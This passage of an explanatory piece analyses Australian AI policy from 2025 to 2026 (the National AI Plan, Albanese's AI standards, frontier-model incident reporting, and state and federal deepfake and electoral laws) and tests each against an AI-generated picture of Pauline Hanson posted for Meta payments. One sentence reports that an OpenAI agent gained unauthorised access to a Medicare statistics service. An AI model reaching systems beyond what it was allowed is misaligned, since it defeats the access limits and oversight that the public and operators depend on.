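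Ministers were also talking about AI as a way to raise productivity. That month the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, held a roundtable on the subject. The head of the prime minister's department surprised some participants by discussing the public service's own use of AI, which had begun with an attempt to stop staff using personal AI accounts for work (Middleton, 2026, *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*).

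The National AI Plan of December 2025 contained no mandatory guardrails. The government would instead rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. In the hiring example, the retailer would still have to obey discrimination law, but no new AI law would require the software company to test its tool for bias.

### The 2026 framework

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese returned to legislation in July 2026, but with different priorities. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, he promised mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" and set up an Office of AI in his department. Large data centres would have to pay for their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. He also promised that artists would control whether AI companies could train on their work, and at what price.

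Albanese said he wasn't trying to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that could drive investment away. The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* supported his position on artists but argued that the standards must also deal with AI systems themselves, especially those used in areas like government decisions, workplaces, health and justice. The 2024 guardrails would have covered many of those systems.

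In September the government began consulting on the details. The proposed standards would apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more and to companies doing large-scale AI training in Australia, according to *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (International Business Times, 2026). The companies training models would have to meet safety and security requirements and report certain incidents to the government. Bogle's co-author Cameron Wilson, who covered the plan for the ABC, wrote in his newsletter that he was "pleasantly surprised" to see safety rules for the most advanced models, which experts had long asked for (cmwlsn, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026).

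The government went further on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, let third parties evaluate their models, maintain security controls and report incidents. A new AI regulator would enforce these duties. They would form part of the Australian Standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

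The new plan therefore revives parts of the 2024 proposal for a much smaller group of companies. The department had already wanted developers of general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities, and to tell the government when they trained especially powerful ones. The new plan is also closer to what Noetel asked for in 2024, since it puts the duties on the companies that build the most advanced models.

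The measures announced in November don't include general duties for organisations that merely use AI. The retailer wouldn't have to tell applicants about its hiring tool or set up a complaints process, and the software company probably wouldn't be covered either unless it also built frontier models. Albanese aims to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027.

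## Would the proposed rules have reached the content she investigated?

The proposed rules would mostly not have reached the content she investigated. If the 2024 guardrails had become law, they would probably have required the company behind an image generator to find ways to mark its pictures as AI-generated. It's less clear that they would have applied to the person posting the pictures, and they wouldn't have covered Meta's payments.

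We can apply the proposed rules to the earlier example of the creator whom Meta pays for an AI-generated picture of Pauline Hanson with a flag and a question about the burqa, assuming she lives in Indonesia. For each rule, we ask who would have a duty, whether the rule covers this picture and who could enforce it. Bogle's known work doesn't address this, so the answers are inferred from the rules' wording and aren't her view.

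### The guardrails

The image generator would probably have counted as high-risk, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave DALL-E, a similar tool, as an example of a general-purpose model. But it might not have if the government had settled on a threshold for computing power.

The creator's use of the generator is harder to classify. The department's principles cover harm to society, and its examples include using generated content to distort how voters see candidates. One picture of Hanson with a flag does little harm, though thousands of them might do more. The European Union's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence an election, but creators like Adira say they want to make money, not influence votes.

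The generator's developer would have to make it possible to label the picture. One method is a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Another is Content Credentials, a record attached to the file that can show who made a picture and whether they used AI. The department acknowledged that even the best methods had drawbacks, so it asked only for "best efforts".

A hidden watermark also doesn't help Facebook users unless Facebook checks for it and displays a label. Even a visible mark may not be enough, since some viewers believed the fake One Nation rally videos that still carried the logos of Google's AI tools. The creator could also switch to an open-source model, run it herself and perhaps alter it so that it adds no watermark. The department hadn't decided what duties should apply to those models.

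It's unclear whether the creator herself would have had a duty. The department proposed duties for deployers but none for end users, whom it defined as people who consume or interact with an AI product. The creator types a request into somebody else's software, like any end user, but she does it to make posts for money, which could make her a deployer. The European rule is clearer. It exempts people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, according to *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a paper for the New South Wales Parliament (Roth and Gotsis, 2026). Someone who posts for a living would find it hard to claim that exemption.

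Meta could have had duties too, because it uses AI to decide which posts people see. The department's examples of harm to society included algorithms that amplify racist and misogynistic content. It also noted that Canada's draft law listed the ranking of posts on social media as a high-impact use of AI. If Australia had done the same, Meta would have had to assess and reduce the risks of the system that spreads the picture. But paying people according to views doesn't require AI, so the guardrails wouldn't have covered the payments.

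Enforcement would have depended on which legal option the government chose. Under an Australian AI Act, a regulator could have taken action directly against the generator's developer. Existing laws mostly put duties on businesses that use AI rather than those that build it. Adding the guardrails to those laws might therefore have left nobody responsible for the missing watermark.

### What the electoral commission can do

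The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) runs federal elections. In May 2024 Tom Rogers, then its commissioner, told senators that it lacked the legal tools and technical capability to deal with false AI-generated content about the election process. The AEC's *Opening Statement* (2024) gives examples such as false information about where to vote or how to fill in a ballot paper. His admission was limited to this kind of content, though summaries can make it sound as if it covered AI-generated political lies in general.

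Rogers wasn't asking to judge political claims either. The commission didn't want a role in policing deepfaked political content, according to iTnews' *AEC checks Meta AI's handling of election questions*. Rogers wanted clear warnings on all AI-generated election material but didn't call for a ban, according to AAP's *Voters should be warned about AI generated election ads*.

Two existing federal rules might apply to the picture. One requires electoral communications to carry an authorisation, which usually means the name and address of whoever approved them. The Australian Electoral Commission's guidance *AI & elections*, last updated in September 2025, explains that the rule covers paid content and content from political participants. The creator isn't a candidate or a party, and nobody paid to advertise the picture. Meta did pay her afterwards, so one could argue that the picture is paid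 content, but this seems a stretch because Meta didn't commission it.

The other rule makes it a crime to mislead people about casting a vote. Courts have read this narrowly, as covering information that could affect how someone completes a ballot paper. A fake video of Hanson telling supporters they could vote by text message might be illegal, but a question about the burqa isn't.

The guidance also says that federal law doesn't ban deepfakes in campaigns or require campaigners to disclose them. The Australian Electoral Commission has difficulty finding them. Without compulsory labels, it would depend on others to identify AI-generated material, according to its *AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Jeff Pope, who now heads the commission, has warned that AI is making democracy harder to protect but doesn't think fixing the problem is solely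 his responsibility, according to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026).

### State laws and federal bills on deepfakes

South Australia and New South Wales have gone further than the federal government. The table applies their laws, and two federal bills that haven't passed, to the picture of Hanson. The details of each measure come from Roth and Gotsis, but the last column is an inference. The state penalties are for individuals.

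| Measure | What it covers | Maximum penalty | Would it cover the picture? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Australia, 2024 | AI-generated election advertisements showing a real person doing something they didn't do | $5,000 | Probably not, as it isn't an advertisement |
| New South Wales, 2026: simulated people | AI-generated electoral material showing a real person doing something they didn't do | $6,600 and six months in prison | Probably, during a state election |
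| New South Wales, 2026: unlabelled content | AI-generated people, events or places that a reasonable person would think are real | $2,200 and six months in prison | Possibly, if it's realistic and has no label |
| Federal electoral bill, 2024 | Materially misleading depictions of candidates, mostly in paid advertisements | $330,000 | Probably not |
| Senator David Pocock's bill, 2025 | AI-generated faces and voices of real people, shared without their consent | $165,000 | Yes, if Hanson hasn't consented |

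New South Wales has the broadest law in force. It covers anything capable of influencing someone's vote, so it wouldn't matter that the creator only wanted money. The offence of publishing unlabelled content could also apply to fake videos of One Nation rallies, because they show events that never happened.

But both New South Wales offences apply only from the formal start of an election until 6 pm on election day. The next state election is in 2027, so the law wouldn't have covered the posts Bogle reported on in June 2026. It also doesn't cover posts that creators write by hand, or genuine footage used in a misleading context, such as the Cronulla clips in the March for Australia video.

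Meta would have a defence in New South Wales if it took no part in deciding what the picture showed and couldn't reasonably have known that it broke the law. This would probably protect the company until somebody reported the picture. After that, Meta would find it harder to claim that it couldn't have known.

South Australia also requires labels on political advertisements that contain AI-generated material, according to Browne's *Deepfakes are changing political campaigning for the worse* (2026). Browne wants other governments to adopt the state's older laws against misleading political advertisements. A petition for such laws in New South Wales drew more than 31,000 signatures and led to a parliamentary debate in November, according to The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026).

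Truth-in-advertising laws would still not cover most of what Bogle found, because the creators aren't buying advertisements. Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology, whose team collected more than 22,000 advertisements from volunteers' phones before the 2025 federal election, told ADM+S (2026) that most political content online is unpaid.

The federal electoral bill had the same limitation, and it lapsed in March 2025 without a debate. Pocock's bill is a better fit because it would apply year round, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, could order Meta to remove the picture. But it would work less well if nobody complained, and politicians may not mind flattering pictures of themselves. Parliament hadn't debated this bill either by 21 April 2026.

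### The misinformation bill

The government's 2024 misinformation bill would have regulated platforms rather than creators. Michael Davis of the University of Technology Sydney wrote that July that the proposal might help with deliberately deceptive, unauthorised political advertising. But he noted that it had no penalties for people who made or spread deepfakes. The government dropped the bill in November 2024, when it didn't have enough support in the Senate.

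The bill probably wouldn't have done much about the picture of Hanson. Asking whether Australia should ban the burqa doesn't make a false claim, even if the creator asks only to start an argument. The bill would have been more relevant to the false stories about Hanson's health.

Platforms instead follow a voluntary code, which the communications regulator monitors. The regulator's August 2025 report found that companies were generally using systems to detect and label AI-generated misinformation, but the report covered only 2024.

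### Free speech and satire

The High Court has held that the Australian Constitution implies a freedom of political communication. A law that burdens this freedom is invalid unless it has a legitimate purpose and is reasonably appropriate and adapted to achieving it. *Dissenting report*, by Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds, lists freedom of political communication as one of four principles for judging electoral changes.

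Protecting voters from deception is surely a legitimate purpose, so a challenge to the New South Wales law would probably depend on whether it goes too far. The High Court has struck down a New South Wales electoral law for this reason before. That law banned political donations from anyone except individuals on the electoral roll, and the court found the ban too broad and not obviously aimed at corruption.

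The offence covering simulated people doesn't require the picture to deceive anyone. Cartoons and animated drawings are exempt, but satire has no general exemption. In 2024, Queensland's Liberal National Party posted a video of the premier, Steven Miles, dancing. The party labelled it as AI-generated, and UTS called it a fairly innocuous parody. A similar video of a New South Wales politician, posted during a state election without written consent, would appear to be illegal even with the label.

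This could affect a lot of political content. Roth and Gotsis describe a study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election, 78.3% of which relied on things like humour and emotion rather than deception. The state opposition wanted a defence for material that was substantially true or fair comment. The government refused, saying the law was already limited enough to protect satire and legitimate opinion.

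A narrower law would be easier to defend. The legal scholar Ray proposed in 2021 that altered images should be illegal only if they were materially inaccurate or misleading about electoral matters, and that satire should have a defence if its publisher identified it as altered. But that law would probably not cover the picture of Hanson, because standing in front of a flag is in character for her. Engagement farms can make money from pictures that don't mislead people about anything important, so a law aimed at deception won't stop them.

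### Enforcing the law abroad

Even if the picture broke the law, Australian authorities would have to work out who posted it, prove it and then collect a fine from someone in Indonesia. They seem unlikely to do this over a single picture. Authorities can more easily pursue an organisation in Australia, such as the construction union whose unauthorised signs are the subject of the Australian Electoral Commission's *Federal Court decision* (2026).

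Platforms are easier to regulate than anonymous creators. In Singapore, the official in charge of an election can order a social media company to remove illegal election advertising, and a company that refuses can be fined up to $1 million. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of only certain kinds of material, such as serious abuse and sexual images shared without consent. Meta decides whether to remove other material, including most political deepfakes.

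### Labels, payment rules and platform duties

Labels restrict speech the least, and they would help people who want to know whether a picture is real. But they might not deter the creator much. If a picture would have earned her $10 and a label reduced its paid views by 20%, she would still make $8 for very little work. Many people who react to the picture may already know it's AI-generated and not care.

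A duty to remove illegal pictures would do more, because a picture can't make money once it's removed. But Meta might remove lawful satire to avoid a fine. Voluntary promises avoid that problem, but they are hard to check. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed an agreement in 2024 to combat deceptive AI in elections. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that vague reporting and a lack of independent verification made the companies' progress hard to assess.

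Payment rules would best suit someone like Adira, who says she posts for the money. Parliament could, for example, bar Meta from paying for unlabelled AI-generated pictures of real politicians. People could still post them, so the rule would burden speech less than a ban. It would also be easier to enforce abroad, because Meta already has to know where to send the money. None of the measures in the table would impose such a rule.

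Under such a rule, Australian satirists who use AI could also lose income if they forgot a label or Meta's software made a mistake. Creators could switch to pictures of flags or handwritten questions about Islam, which would still earn money. A broader ban on paying for political posts would close that gap, but Meta would have to decide what counts as political, and many journalists and campaigners would lose income. Neither rule would affect the Vietnamese pages, which don't rely on Meta's payments.
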